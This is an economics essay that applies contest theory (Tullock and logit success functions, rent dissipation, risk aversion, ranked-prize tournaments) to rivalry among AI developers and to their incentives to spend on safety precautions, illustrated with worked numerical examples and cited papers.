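# Proportional-payoff contests and the safety incentives of market-share rivalry

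## Contests, market shares and prizes

In economics, a contest is a situation in which rivals compete for a prize, or a share of one, by spending money, time or effort that they cannot recover. Examples include lawsuits, lobbying campaigns and patent races. The rivalry between developers of advanced AI models is also a contest, since a developer that has spent billions on chips and researchers does not get the money back when customers prefer another product. Many models of AI competition treat this rivalry as a winner-take-all race, in which one developer receives everything and the rest receive nothing. But several companies can also sell competing AI models at the same time, and then a developer that falls slightly behind loses only some of its customers. It is not obvious whether such a market makes developers more careful about safety, and the answer depends on details of the payoffs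 that are easy to confuse.

Suppose that three developers, A, B and C, have models that score 105, 100 and 95 on some common scale of capability, and that the market is worth $30 billion a year in profit. The figures are invented. Their payoffs under three different rules look like this:

| Rule | A (105) | B (100) | C (95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best takes all | $30 billion | nothing | nothing |
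| One winner, with chances proportional to capability | 35% chance of $30 billion | 33.3% chance of $30 billion | 31.7% chance of $30 billion |
| The market divides in proportion to capability | $10.5 billion | $10 billion | $9.5 billion |

If the most capable developer takes the whole market, C gains nothing from one more point of capability because it would still trail, while B would gain $30 billion from the six points it needs to pass A. If the market is divided in proportion to capability, one more point brings each of the three between $65 million and $70 million. The lottery gives the same average payoffs as the divided market, so a developer that cares only about average profit has no reason to behave differently under the two, but one that fears ruin or badly wants to win might.

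According to Corchón's *The theory of contests*, a modeler has to specify the contestants, the actions open to them, the prize, the cost of each action, and a contest success function. This function turns everyone's efforts into chances of winning or, in another interpretation Corchón allows, shares of the prize. A contestant's payoff is its chance or share multiplied by the value of the prize, minus the cost of its action. To predict behavior, economists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no contestant can gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium need not be good for the contestants. If A, B and C all halved their capabilities, the proportional rule would leave their shares unchanged, yet none of them would want to be the only one to cut back.

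### The ratio form and decisiveness

The most common contest success function is the Tullock or ratio form. Write x₁, x₂ and so on for the contestants' capabilities. Contestant i then receives

sᵢ = xᵢʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ)

where sᵢ is either a share or a chance of winning, and the exponent r measures decisiveness, meaning how strongly a small lead raises the leader's share. With only two developers, at 110 and 100, the leader has 52.4 percent at r = 1. At r = 5 the same lead brings 61.7 percent, and at r = 20 it brings 87.1 percent. The ratio of the two shares is simply 1.1 multiplied by itself r times, which is why it grows so fast. Near a tie between two rivals there is a handy approximation: a lead of one percent in capability adds about r/4 percentage points of share, so a quarter of a point at r = 1 and five points at r = 20.

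In a market, r reflects how readily customers act on small differences in quality. It is low when customers want different things from a model or have built their software around one supplier, and high when they all compare the same test scores and can switch in an afternoon.

The exponent also depends on what x measures. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that a lab must quadruple its research compute to double its pace of progress. Under such an assumption, a contest with r = 4 when x is the pace of progress has r = 2 when x is compute. Any claim about how decisive a lead is should therefore specify what the lead is measured in.

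An alternative, the logit or difference form, puts exp(kxᵢ) in the place of xᵢʳ. For two contestants the share of the first becomes

s₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(k(x₂ − x₁)))

so that only the gap between them matters, and k plays the part of r. Take k = 0.05. A developer at 110 facing a rival at 100 has 62 percent. If both double, to 220 and 200, the gap is now 20 points and the leader's share climbs to 73 percent, whereas the ratio form would leave it unchanged.

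The ratio and logit forms are the same function on different scales. Since xʳ equals exp(r ln x), the ratio form is the logit form applied to the logarithms of capability, as Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013) point out in *Contest functions*. If each extra point on a capability index represents the same percentage improvement in the underlying quantity, applying the logit form to index points is equivalent to applying the ratio form to that quantity.

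The two recent economic models of AI rivalry that bear most directly on shared markets both compare rivals by differences, either in arrival dates or in capability. In Gan's model, three labs compete for a commercial prize, and a logit rule sets each lab's chance of winning from the dates at which they reach a given level of AI. In the baseline, arriving one month before two tied rivals raises a lab's chance from 33.3 to about 35 percent. Gan chose this sensitivity so that racing labs would put half their compute into research, rather than estimating it from market data. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), each of two firms' profits rises exponentially with its own capability and falls exponentially with its rival's. The model has no contest success function as such, but dividing one firm's profit by the sum of both gives exactly the logit form. Total profit is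 not fixed, however, and both firms earn more when they advance together.

### Very high decisiveness

In an all-pay auction, every bidder pays its bid and the highest bidder takes the object. It is the limit of the ratio form as r grows without bound. Even r = 100 is some way from that limit. At that exponent, a developer at 110 takes 99.99 percent against a rival at 100, but a developer at 101 takes only 73 percent. In the limit, a developer with any lead takes the whole prize, and the prize is split only if there is an exact tie.

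This holds whether the formula gives each contestant's chance of winning or share of the prize. As r rises, a market that customers divide by relative capability gradually becomes a winner-take-all race. In *A survey of experimental research on contests, all-pay auctions and tournaments*, Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2014) count Tullock contests, all-pay auctions and tournaments as three canonical models. A tournament ranks contestants and fixes a prize for each place.

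### Where the models came from

The ratio form is named after Gordon Tullock, whose 1967 and 1980 papers were about rent-seeking. Rent-seeking is the use of resources to obtain a privilege, such as a protected monopoly, that already exists and that somebody will get anyway. *Rent Seeking*, a later working paper, credits Tullock with recognizing that such prizes cause social losses because rivals use up resources unproductively in fighting over them. Jia and colleagues trace the formula further back, to the psychologist Luce, who proposed it in 1959 for choices by individuals. They also note that a 1958 advertising game already had the ratio form.

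In the discrete-choice model that McFadden developed in the 1970s, a person picks the option with the highest value after adding a random personal taste. For a particular distribution of tastes, the probability of each choice has the logit form. A sale to a single buyer is then a lottery, but across millions of buyers the random tastes average out and each option's probability becomes its market share.

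Patent races supplied a third route. In the model of Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, each firm makes one investment and completes its project at a random date, and the first to finish takes the whole prize. A larger investment raises the firm's rate of discovery, and its chance of eventually finishing first is its own rate divided by the sum of all the rates. A firm with a rate of 0.2 a year therefore beats a single rival with a rate of 0.1 two times in three. The formula is the same as for proportional shares, even though the prize is winner-take-all. *Strategically Equivalent Contests* (Chowdhury and Sheremeta, 2012) cites a result by Baye and Hoppe (2003) that gives conditions under which patent races and research tournaments are strategically equivalent to Tullock contests.

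Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, contrasts a patent-race model by Gilbert and Newbery, where the firm that spends most is certain to win, with one by Reinganum, where spending only improves the odds. In the first model, an established monopolist has good reason to outbid a newcomer for a modest improvement. In the second, the monopolist invests less than the challenger in sweeping inventions and, by Reinganum's argument, in some modest ones too. Economists therefore knew from patent races, well before anyone applied contest models to AI, that the success function can determine which firm invests more.

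*Contest success functions* (Skaperdas, 1996) derives the ratio form from general conditions, which gives it a justification beyond being easy to work with. Any positive effort should bring some chance of winning. More effort should help the contestant who makes it and hurt the others, and contestants' identities should not matter. If one contestant leaves, the relative chances of those who stay should not change. Together these conditions imply that each contestant's chance of winning is their score divided by the sum of all scores. If we also require that only the proportions between efforts matter, so that doubling everyone's effort changes nothing, the result is the ratio form. If we instead require that only the differences matter, the result is the logit form.

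The condition about departures is the debatable one. Corchón's counterexample is a sports league of three teams in which Team 1 does well against Team 2 but has uncertain results against Team 3. Team 1 and Team 2 each win the league half the time when all three play, but Team 1 always wins if Team 3 leaves. Something similar could easily happen among AI developers. If B and C both sell mainly to programmers, most of C's customers should move to B when C exits, but the ratio form would split them almost evenly between A and B.

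The condition that only proportions count also excludes a head start. Yu (2025), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, relaxes it so that a contestant can have a fixed score before making any effort. If three contestants each start with a score of 1 and add efforts of 2, 1 and 0, the first has a one-half chance of winning. If everyone's effort doubles, that chance rises to five ninths, because the starting scores are now a smaller share of the total. A developer whose customers stay out of habit is in roughly the same position as a contestant with a head start.

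### Divisibility, decisiveness and luck

Whether a prize can be divided is a separate question from how much a small lead matters, but people often use "winner-take-all" to mean that a small lead matters a great deal and "shared market" to mean that it matters little. At r = 20, the three developers at 105, 100 and 95 still divide the $30 billion, but A takes $19.8 billion, B $7.5 billion and C $2.7 billion. In the lottery in the table above, the prize is not shared, yet a five-point lead hardly matters. Several AI companies have paying customers, which is good evidence that the prize is divisible but poor evidence that falling behind would do them little harm.

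A prize is usually divisible when the winner cannot exclude its rivals. Gilbert's survey separates inventions that one firm can keep to itself, for instance through a strong patent, from those that rivals can also develop independently and sell. When rivals can do this, the first inventor gets a head start, and the market ends up with several suppliers.

Luck can enter a contest at two points, in production and in the award. Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020), in *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, separate the two. In their model a player's performance is effort multiplied by a random factor, which is luck in production. The prize then goes to the best performance, goes to the winner of a lottery weighted by performance, or is split in proportion to performance. Only the lottery adds luck at the award stage, but under the best-performance rule a player choosing how hard to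 work still faces considerable luck from production. In one treatment the random factor lies between 0.5 and 1.5, which implies that a player who exerts a tenth more effort than the rival wins about 59 percent of the time. When efforts are nearly equal, the best-performance rule in this treatment responds to effort like a ratio form with r = 4.

For AI developers, luck in production comes from how a training run or research bet turns out, so a developer's income can be very uncertain even in a perfectly divisible market.

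### Precautions and who bears the harm

In all these models, capability is a single scale of what a developer's AI system can do that customers or rivals care about. Safety precautions are the time, compute or money that a developer spends to reduce the chance or size of harm from its system. Resources spent on precautions are not available for improving capability. In the baseline of Gan's model, labs use 45 percent of their compute to serve customers, 50 percent for capability research and 5 percent for safety research.

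The value of a precaution to the developer that takes it depends on who would bear the harm. A private accident is a failure that mainly harms the developer that caused it, such as a faulty product that drives away its customers. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), an experiment in which AI systems play a development race, includes a pure case. Two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Each unsafe choice adds to a company's own risk of a setback, but a company that finishes behind never faces that risk, however many unsafe choices it made. If the winner suffers a setback, it loses everything it earned in the race and its rival loses nothing.

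A shared catastrophe is a failure at one developer that destroys value for all developers and for others. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models a contest with the ratio form at r = 1. If a disaster occurs, nobody receives the prize and every player also incurs a disaster cost. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman sets every firm's payoff to zero after a disaster.

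B has $10 billion of the $30 billion market and can take a precaution that lowers its chance of a failure by one percentage point. If the failure would be a private accident that wipes out B's profit, the precaution is worth $100 million to B on average. A and C would gain from the accident, because they would divide B's customers between them. If the failure would be a shared catastrophe that wipes out the whole market, the precaution is still worth $100 million to B, but it also saves A and C a total of $200 million. If the precaution costs $150 million, B declines to pay for it in either case. The industry as a whole loses nothing from that decision if the risk is a private accident, but if the risk is a catastrophe, it forgoes a precaution worth $300 million, twice its price.

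Even that sum covers only the AI companies. Fudenberg and Koh remark that the firms in their model ignore any wider social loss, and that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms took it into account. Gan's benchmark of perfect coordination among the labs also omits losses to the public, because it maximizes only what the labs stand to keep.

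## How much rivals spend when the market is shared in proportion

How much a developer can spend on precautions depends partly on how much it spends on competing. Contest theory gives an exact figure for competitive spending in the simplest case, where identical firms compete for a fixed prize and care only about average profit.

Let n firms compete for a prize worth V, and let firm i spend xᵢ. Its payoff is its share of the prize minus its spending:

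πᵢ = V · xᵢʳ / (x₁ʳ + … + xₙʳ) − xᵢ

Suppose the firm raises its spending by one percent. The top of the fraction grows by r percent. The bottom grows too, because the firm's own effort is part of the total, and this shrinks the gain by a factor of 1 − sᵢ, where sᵢ is the firm's share. The share therefore rises by r·sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) percentage points. The firm should keep adding money until that extra share is worth no more than it costs, which happens at

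xᵢ = r·sᵢ(1 − sᵢ)·V

Identical firms end up with equal shares of 1/n, and putting this into the formula gives

x = r(n − 1)V / n²

Together the firms spend r(n − 1)V/n, which rises towards rV as n grows. The fraction of the prize they spend, r(n − 1)/n, is called dissipation. Each firm keeps V(n − r(n − 1))/n².

When three firms compete for a prize of 100 and r = 1, each spends 22.2, receives 33.3 and keeps 11.1, so together they spend two thirds of the prize. At r = 1.5, each spends all of the 33.3 it receives, so dissipation is complete.

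At r = 1, if the other two firms spend Y between them, the third does best by spending √(100Y) − Y. When they spend 22.2 each, this formula also gives 22.2, so 22.2 is a resting point. If they spent only 10 each, the third firm would spend 24.7, but if they spent 40 each, it would spend only 9.4. So moderate spending by rivals encourages a firm to spend, while heavy spending discourages it.

### When decisiveness is too high

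The formula holds only if no firm would rather quit, which requires r to be at most n/(n − 1). The limit is 2 for two firms, 1.5 for three and 1.11 for ten. If three firms followed the formula at r = 1.75, each would spend 38.9 and receive 33.3.

*Asymmetric Contests with General Technologies* (Cornes and Hartley, 2001) shows that when r lies between 1 and 2, there are equilibria in which m firms compete and the rest stay out. Each active firm spends r(m − 1)V/m², and m can be at most r/(r − 1). At r = 1.75, only two of the three firms compete. They spend 43.75 each and keep 6.25, while the third could not recover its spending at any level. The theory does not determine which firm stays out. At exactly r = 1.5, there is also a second equilibrium in which two firms spend 37.5 each and the third spends nothing. Full dissipation is therefore only one possible outcome in the three-firm example,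 and the firms would prefer the other if they could agree on which of them stays out.

Above r = 2 there is no steady outcome. Two firms that followed the formula would both lose money, but if one quit, the other would cut its spending to almost nothing, and the first would then want to return. Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2020) note in *Rent dissipation in share contests* that the only equilibrium for two players is then in mixed strategies, where each firm picks its spending at random so that its rival cannot predict it.

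These limits apply to r measured in spending, so they do not rule out the steep markets described earlier, where r was 5 or 20 in capability. If ten percent more spending buys only about one percent more capability, a market with r = 10 in capability has r = 1 in spending. Customers can therefore be very sensitive to small differences between models while r in spending stays low, if improving capability is expensive enough.

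### Shares, raffles and patent races

Suppose instead that one firm receives the whole 100, and a raffle picks the winner with chances proportional to xʳ. At r = 1, a firm that spends 22.2 gains 77.8 if it wins and loses 22.2 if it doesn't. It wins a third of the time, so its average gain is 11.1, the same amount it would keep for certain in the divided market. The two amounts are equal for every combination of spending, not only at the equilibrium, because the average payoff in the raffle is also πᵢ. Risk-neutral firms, which care only about the average, therefore spend the same under either rule.

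The divided version also corresponds to a standard textbook market. Cornes and Hartley (2008), in *Risk aversion in symmetric and asymmetric contests*, point out that the contest among risk-neutral players is equivalent to a market in which firms choose how much to produce (Cournot competition) and customers spend the same total whatever the price. If customers spend 100 and one firm supplies 40 percent of the output, it collects 40. When a firm expands, it pushes the price down for everyone, so its rivals lose revenue.

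*The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games* (Baye and Hoppe, 2003) connected contests of this kind with two models of innovation, the patent race and the innovation tournament. Keller, reviewing the literature on innovation tournaments, explains that firms in a patent race try to be first to reach a given standard, at an uncertain date, while firms in a tournament try to have the best result by a deadline.

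In the tournament case, each firm pays for some number of independent attempts, and the firm with the best attempt wins. The quality of every attempt is drawn from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the best. A firm that makes 200 of the 300 attempts therefore wins with probability 2/3, which is the probability given by the Tullock formula with r = 1.

In Loury's patent race, where each firm makes a single investment at the start, the match with a Tullock contest is exact if the investment buys a discovery rate of xʳ and firms do not mind waiting for the prize. With an interest rate ρ, the prospect of winning is worth

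V · xᵢʳ / (ρ + x₁ʳ + … + xₙʳ)

If two firms have discovery rates of 0.2 and 0.1 a year and the interest rate is 10 percent, the faster firm's prospect is worth half of V today, compared with two thirds without discounting. The race is still a Tullock contest, but the present value of the prize grows with total effort because more effort brings the discovery forward. The prize also grows with effort in a tournament where a better invention is worth more, because more attempts raise the quality of the best one. The fixed-prize formula therefore applies only when neither delay nor quality changes the value of what the winner receives. It also assumes that each firm makes a single payment at the start. A firm that pays for research year by year saves money when a rival finishes early, which changes its incentives.

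Within those conditions, it makes no difference to spending whether AI developers race to be the first past some threshold, compete to have the best model on a given date, or divide the revenue continuously. What matters is the size of the prize and how strongly spending affects the odds or the shares. For three firms and a prize of 100:

| r (in spending) | Each firm spends | Total spending | Each firm keeps |
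|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5.6 | 16.7 | 27.8 |
| 0.5 | 11.1 | 33.3 | 22.2 |
| 1 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 1.5 | 33.3 | 100 | 0 |

Lower decisiveness therefore softens competition, but sharing the market does not by itself. Moving from "the best takes all" to "everyone gets a share in proportion to capability" both divides the prize and lowers r from infinity to 1, and only the lower r reduces spending. In a market worth $30 billion a year, a fall in r from 1 to 0.5 would leave each of three developers with $3.3 billion that it no longer needs for the contest. The model does not yet include precautions, so it leaves open whether any of that money would go to safety.

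### Fear of losing and the value of an extra dollar

The equality between shares and raffles quickly fails once firms care about more than average profit, and according to Dickson and colleagues, it holds only in the simplest settings.

A risk-averse firm values an extra dollar more when it is poor than when it is rich. In a raffle, this gives the firm a reason to spend less, because each dollar spent hurts most if the firm loses, and a reason to spend more, because each dollar also makes losing less likely. The later paper by Cornes and Hartley reviews work showing that, on balance, risk aversion can either raise or lower spending.

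The effect of risk aversion on total effort becomes predictable when firms are also prudent, meaning that the value of an extra dollar falls quickly at first and more slowly as the firm gets richer. Cornes and Hartley prove that if all the contestants are prudent and none has more than a one-half chance of winning, total effort is no higher than among risk-neutral rivals. The one-half condition matters because a favorite may be willing to spend more, since it will probably win and easily afford the cost. A contestant that will probably lose pays for its effort mostly when each dollar matters more to it.

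To get a feeling for the size of the effect, imagine three firms that would each accept a sure 38 in place of a coin-flip for 100, and let their attitude to risk be the same at every level of wealth. In the raffle at r = 1 they spend 17.8 each, compared with 22.2 for risk-neutral firms. If the market is divided instead, there is no gamble in the award. Each firm simply wants the largest profit, and spending goes back up to 22.2. For cautious firms, then, a shared market can bring *more* spending than a raffle in the same proportions. (Luck in research remains either way.)

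Risk aversion can also lead identical contestants to behave differently. One of the paper's examples has ten identical contestants with a particular form of risk aversion. Scaled to a prize of 100, there is an equilibrium in which each spends 5.6, but there are others in which three spend 18.4 and seven spend nothing. Risk-neutral contestants would spend 9 each. In large contests, the more risk-averse contestants also tend to drop out, so those who remain are the least risk-averse. This undoes part of the reduction in spending and is a reason to be careful about assuming that an industry is cautious because most people would be.

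Dickson and colleagues instead study a share contest in which each additional slice of the prize is worth less to a contestant than the one before, while the cost of effort is still measured in money. If a slice of size z is worth the square root of z, a prize a hundred times larger attracts only ten times as much spending. Large prizes therefore attract little effort for their size, and small ones can attract more than they are worth. The paper offers this as one explanation for overspending in laboratory contests. The same assumption also allows a steady equilibrium at higher decisiveness. With three contestants and square-root values, r can take any value below 2, compared with a limit of 1.5 in the basic model.

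I find this more convincing for lobbying, one of the paper's intended applications, than for companies. A farm group may care a lot about the first concession from a government and much less about the fifth. But a company's revenue and research budget are both in dollars, and its shareholders have little reason to value a dollar of revenue less than a dollar of cost. For a commercial AI market, I would keep the linear version as the starting point.

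### Why laggards give up

Rivals are rarely identical. Suppose that A and B are equally efficient, while C has to spend two dollars to achieve what they achieve with one. The prize is still 100 and the market is divided. The rule xᵢ = r·sᵢ(1 − sᵢ)·V continues to hold for each active firm's spending in dollars, but the shares now differ:

| r (in spending) | C's share | C spends | C keeps | A and B each spend |
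|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.6% | 9.0 | 14.6 | 11.8 |
| 0.8 | 14.0% | 9.6 | 4.4 | 19.6 |
| 1 | none | nothing | nothing | 25 |

The laggard has a decent business at r = 0.5. When r rises to 1, it drops out and the leaders more than double their spending.

Whether a firm stays active depends on the number of strong rivals as well as on r. Corchón gives the exact condition at r = 1. A firm facing a single leader never quits, however inefficient it is. With two equally efficient leaders, it quits once its costs are twice theirs, and with ten, it quits once its costs are about 11 percent higher than theirs.

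In that two-firm case, the leader and the laggard spend the same amount, because s(1 − s) is the same for a share of one third as for a share of two thirds. If one is twice as efficient as the other at r = 1, both spend 22.2, but the leader keeps 44.4 and the laggard 11.1. Corchón's calculations, translated into costs, show that a strong contestant does better by competing than under an even split with no contest if its efficiency advantage exceeds about 2.4 to 1. A developer with that kind of lead would turn down a truce that divided the market equally, even though the truce would save it all its competitive spending.

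When r is below 1, a laggard stays in however many rivals it faces, because the curve xʳ is infinitely steep at zero and so the first dollar always brings in more than it costs. In their earlier paper, Cornes and Hartley criticize this feature as economically implausible and show that firms can drop out again if the formula is changed slightly to limit the return on the first dollar. The criticism seems right for AI, where a firm can't develop a frontier model with a tiny investment. The safer conclusion is that a firm can survive a larger handicap when decisiveness is low, not that laggards never leave.

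Above r = 1, small efforts achieve almost nothing, so a laggard has to compete on a substantial scale or not at all. A firm's profit after spending is s(1 − r(1 − s))V, which is negative for any share s below 1 − 1/r. No firm can therefore survive with less than 20 percent of the market at r = 1.25, or less than a third at r = 1.5. A company that covers its costs with a steady 10 percent share suggests that r in spending is no more than about 1.1. I would not rely too heavily on that inference, because the formula leaves out loyal customers and specialization, either of which a real company may have.

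High decisiveness also does not guarantee that the best firms remain. Cornes and Hartley note that when r exceeds 1, less efficient contestants can be active while more efficient ones stay out. If r = 1.5 and two firms spend 37.5 each, a third firm that is ten percent more efficient would lose money at every scale of entry, as long as the first two did not cut back.

### A market that grows with effort

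So far the prize has been fixed, which is reasonable for lobbying but strange for a technology whose customers buy more of it as it improves. Corchón's survey covers a prize that grows with total effort. In the simplest version, each dollar that any firm spends adds a dollars to the market, where a is less than 1. At r = 1, a firm's share of this growth comes to exactly a dollars for every dollar it spends itself. Its effort effectively costs 1 − a instead of 1, and so each firm spends

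x = (n − 1)V₀ / (n²(1 − a))

where V₀ is what the market would be worth without any growth. With V₀ = 100, three firms and a = 0.5, each firm spends 44.4 instead of 22.2. The market grows from 100 to 166.7, but each firm still keeps 11.1, because competition has absorbed the whole of the increase. One might have hoped that a growing market would take the pressure off, since there is more to go around. In this model it makes the firms spend twice as much and leaves them no richer.

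A constant a below 1 also means that the industry never recovers what it spends on growth. More realistically, the first investments are very productive and later ones less so. Suppose that total spending of X creates a market worth 400X/(X + 100), which has the same form as the patent race with interest. If three firms could coordinate, they would spend 33.3 each. Their combined spending of 100 would create a market worth 200, and each would make a profit of 33.3. Competing at r = 1, they spend 69.9 each, the market is worth 271, and each makes only 20.4. About the first half of their combined spending adds more to the market than it costs the firms, and the rest adds less. Customers may well welcome the extra spending if it brings them better products, but the firms do not take that benefit into account. A promise of restraint would not hold without some way to enforce it. If two of the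 firms kept to 33.3, the third would do best by spending 91.5, which would raise its profit from 33.3 to about 50.

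## Prizes by rank

Some rewards depend only on a developer's rank. A government agency might buy AI services from only the two best suppliers, or a phone maker might install the top-ranked model as its default assistant and keep the runner-up as a backup. A contest with fixed prizes for first place, second place and so on is called a ranked-prize tournament. It lies between a shared market and a single prize, because the losers may still receive something but a narrow win earns the same prize as a wide one.

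### The gap between prizes

The standard model comes from Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, who wanted to explain pay inside companies. Two workers each choose how much to invest in their skills. A worker's output is this investment plus luck, and the worker with the higher output receives W₁ while the other receives W₂. When the two are equally able, each invests until

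C′(μ) = (W₁ − W₂) · g(0)

Here μ is the level of skill and C′(μ) is the cost of one more unit of it. g(0) measures how likely contestants are to have nearly equal luck, and therefore how much one more unit of skill raises the chance of winning. If luck is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, g(0) is about 0.28/σ.

Suppose two developers compete for prizes of 60 and 40, and luck has a standard deviation of 10 points of capability. One more point of capability raises a developer's chance of first place by 2.8 percentage points. That is worth 0.56, because first place pays 20 more than second. The extra point is worth 1.7 if the prizes are 80 and 20, but 0.56 again if they are 80 and 60, because the gap is again 20. For a given gap, the level of the prizes affects only whether a contestant enters.

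Effort is more valuable when luck matters less, so g(0) has the same role here as decisiveness in the Tullock contest, where two equal rivals each spend r/4 of the gap. Lazear and Rosen note that a steady equilibrium exists only when chance is a significant factor, and the same is true of the Tullock contest.

In their model, employers set the prizes, and competition for workers leads them to widen the gap between prizes when luck matters more, which restores the incentive to invest. Nobody adjusts prizes this way for AI developers, so if research results become less predictable, the reward for an extra dollar of research falls.

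### Awarding prizes one after another

With three or more contestants, a model also needs a rule for who comes second. Clark and Riis (1996), in *A multi-winner nested rent-seeking contest*, proposed one that extends the Tullock contest. Everyone spends once, and the Tullock formula gives each contestant's chance of winning the first prize. The winner then leaves, and the same formula gives the others' chances of winning the second prize, based on their original spending. If three firms spend 50, 30 and 20, the biggest spender has a 50 percent chance of coming first. If it does, the other two have chances of 60 and 40 percent of coming second.

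This procedure describes the order in which firms finish a patent race like Loury's. The same formula, with discovery rates in place of spending, gives each remaining firm's chance of finishing next.

Clark and Riis treat prizes of equal size, but the same method works for unequal ones. Take three equal firms at r = 1. If one of them spends one percent more, its chance of first place rises by 0.22 percentage points and its chance of second place by 0.06, while its chance of coming last falls by 0.28. Multiplying these changes by the prizes and setting the total equal to the extra cost gives each firm's spending:

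x = ⅓ (⅔V₁ + ⅙V₂ − ⅚V₃)

The three weights add up to zero, so an equal increase in all the prizes changes nothing. Rearranging the formula shows that, just as with two contestants, only the gaps count:

x = (2/9)(V₁ − V₂) + (5/18)(V₂ − V₃)

The gap between second and third place matters slightly more than the gap between first and second. For a total prize of 100, this gives:

| First / second / third | Each firm spends | Each firm keeps on average |
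|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 22.2 | 11.1 |
| 60 / 40 / 0 | 15.6 | 17.8 |
| 50 / 50 / 0 | 13.9 | 19.4 |
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 12.2 | 21.1 |
| 40 / 35 / 25 | 3.9 | 29.4 |

Splitting the prize 60/30/10 instead of giving it all to first place therefore cuts spending by 45 percent. Spending would be equally low in a market divided by relative capability only if the decisiveness of spending were as low as 0.55. Moving 40 from first place to second accounts for two thirds of the reduction, and moving 10 from second to third accounts for the rest. A prize for last place discourages spending especially strongly because a firm can collect it without trying.

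The reduction depends heavily on having only three firms. With ten equal firms, the same 60/30/10 split lowers each firm's spending only from 9.0 to 8.4. A firm then has to work for third place, and prizes as far down as sixth place encourage effort. Clark and Riis prove that when there are very many contestants, together they spend the entire prize money, however many equal prizes there are.

Clark and Riis were correcting an earlier model by Berry, in which offering several prizes seemed to make contestants spend much less. They showed that Berry's formula awarded one prize according to spending and the others by an even lottery among the remaining contestants. With three firms and two prizes of 50, each firm spends 5.6 under Berry's rule, compared with 13.9 in the nested contest. So it matters whether customers distinguish the second-best developer from the third-best, or whether those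 who miss out on the leader choose more or less at random.

Clark and Riis also say that there is no unique way to pick several winners. One could, for example, pick the loser first, with chances inversely proportional to spending. The 60/30/10 split would then give 12.8, almost the same as before, but the weight on the second prize would change from +⅙ to −⅙. A generous split softens competition under either method, but whether a second prize on its own encourages or discourages effort depends on which method is used.

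### When more equal prizes raise effort

In 1902, before contest theory existed, Francis Galton asked how to split £100 between the two best competitors and suggested a ratio of about three to one. He did not say what the organizer was trying to achieve, so his answer was somewhat arbitrary. Later economists usually assume that the organizer wants as much total effort as possible.

In the nested contest, a fixed sum of prize money produces the most spending when it all goes to a single prize. Adding a second prize of 30 to a first prize of 100 raises spending slightly, from 22.2 to 23.9, but requires extra prize money. Other models, which separate effort (what a contestant achieves) from its cost, give different answers. The cost is convex if each further unit of effort is more expensive than the one before, which is a natural assumption for AI capability.

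*The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (Moldovanu and Sela, 2001) assumes that contestants differ in ability, that each knows only its own ability, and that the highest effort always wins. A single prize produces the most effort if the cost of effort is linear or concave, but several prizes may be better if it is convex.

One of their examples has three contestants whose cost per unit of effort lies anywhere between 0.5 and 1 with equal likelihood. With linear costs and a total prize of 100, Moldovanu and Sela's formulas imply these efforts:

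| Cost per unit of effort | One prize of 100 | Two prizes of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (the ablest) | 154.5 | 61.4 |
| 0.75 | 30.1 | 42.5 |
| 0.90 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
| Average over all abilities | 45.5 | 38.6 |

The second prize gives weaker contestants a prize they can realistically win, so they try harder. It also makes losing less painful for the strongest, who cut back a lot. With linear costs, the loss of effort at the top is always larger than the gain elsewhere. With convex costs, the strongest contestants cut back less because their marginal cost of effort is high, while the weak can increase their effort at a low marginal cost. When cost rises with the square of effort, the best split in this example is about 63/37, but it raises average effort only about 4 percent above the level with a single prize.

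Fang, Noe and Strack (2020) reach a stronger conclusion in *Turning Up the Heat*. When contestants are identical and have convex costs, more unequal prizes always discourage effort, and so does adding contestants. This model also has no luck, so contestants choose their effort at random from a range, as two firms do in a Tullock contest when r is above 2.

With three firms, a total prize of 100 and a cost equal to the square of effort, the outcomes are:

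| First / second / third | Average effort | Average spending | Each firm keeps on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 5.0 | 33.3 | 0 |
| 50 / 50 / 0 | 5.6 | 33.3 | 0 |
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 4.5 | 23.3 | 10 |

Competition leaves the firms with nothing beyond the prize for last place, which they could have had without any effort. As long as that prize is zero, they spend everything they win, however the prize money is split. The split affects only how efficiently they spend it. With a single prize, effort ranges from 0 to 10, and with two equal prizes, from 0 to 7.1. Erratic effort is wasteful when costs are convex. A firm that alternates between 0 and 10 spends 50 on average for an average effort of 5, twice what a firm that always chooses 5 spends.

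The best scheme in this setting gives nothing to whoever comes last and the same prize to everyone else. Ryvkin and Wu (2026), in *Robust prizes in all-pay contests with loss aversion*, extend this result to contestants who feel losses more strongly than gains. The best prize for last place is still zero if the aversion is moderate. If it is strong, a contestant with a small chance of a prize may stay out to avoid disappointment, so a small payment for coming last becomes worthwhile. This seems more relevant to employees competing for an award than to companies.

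Luck explains much of the disagreement between these models. In the nested contest, chance weakens competition between the firms, so they keep part of the prize, and a more even split lets them keep more, even with convex costs. Without luck, identical firms compete away everything above the last prize, and a more even split of the other prizes only makes their spending steadier and more productive. Private differences in ability leave the stronger contestants with a profit and mean that different prizes matter to different contestants.

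In *Choosing Your Own Luck*, Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025) let identical contestants choose both how hard they work and how risky their projects are. A single prize then maximizes average effort whether effort costs are convex or concave, because contestants can replace erratic effort with steady effort on a risky project.

Some experiments support the idea that several prizes can help. *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2010) cites a maze-solving experiment by Freeman and Gelber in which total performance was higher with multiple prizes than with one. It also cites an experiment by Müller and Schotter that broadly supported Moldovanu and Sela's theory, although low-ability participants dropped out more often than the theory predicts.

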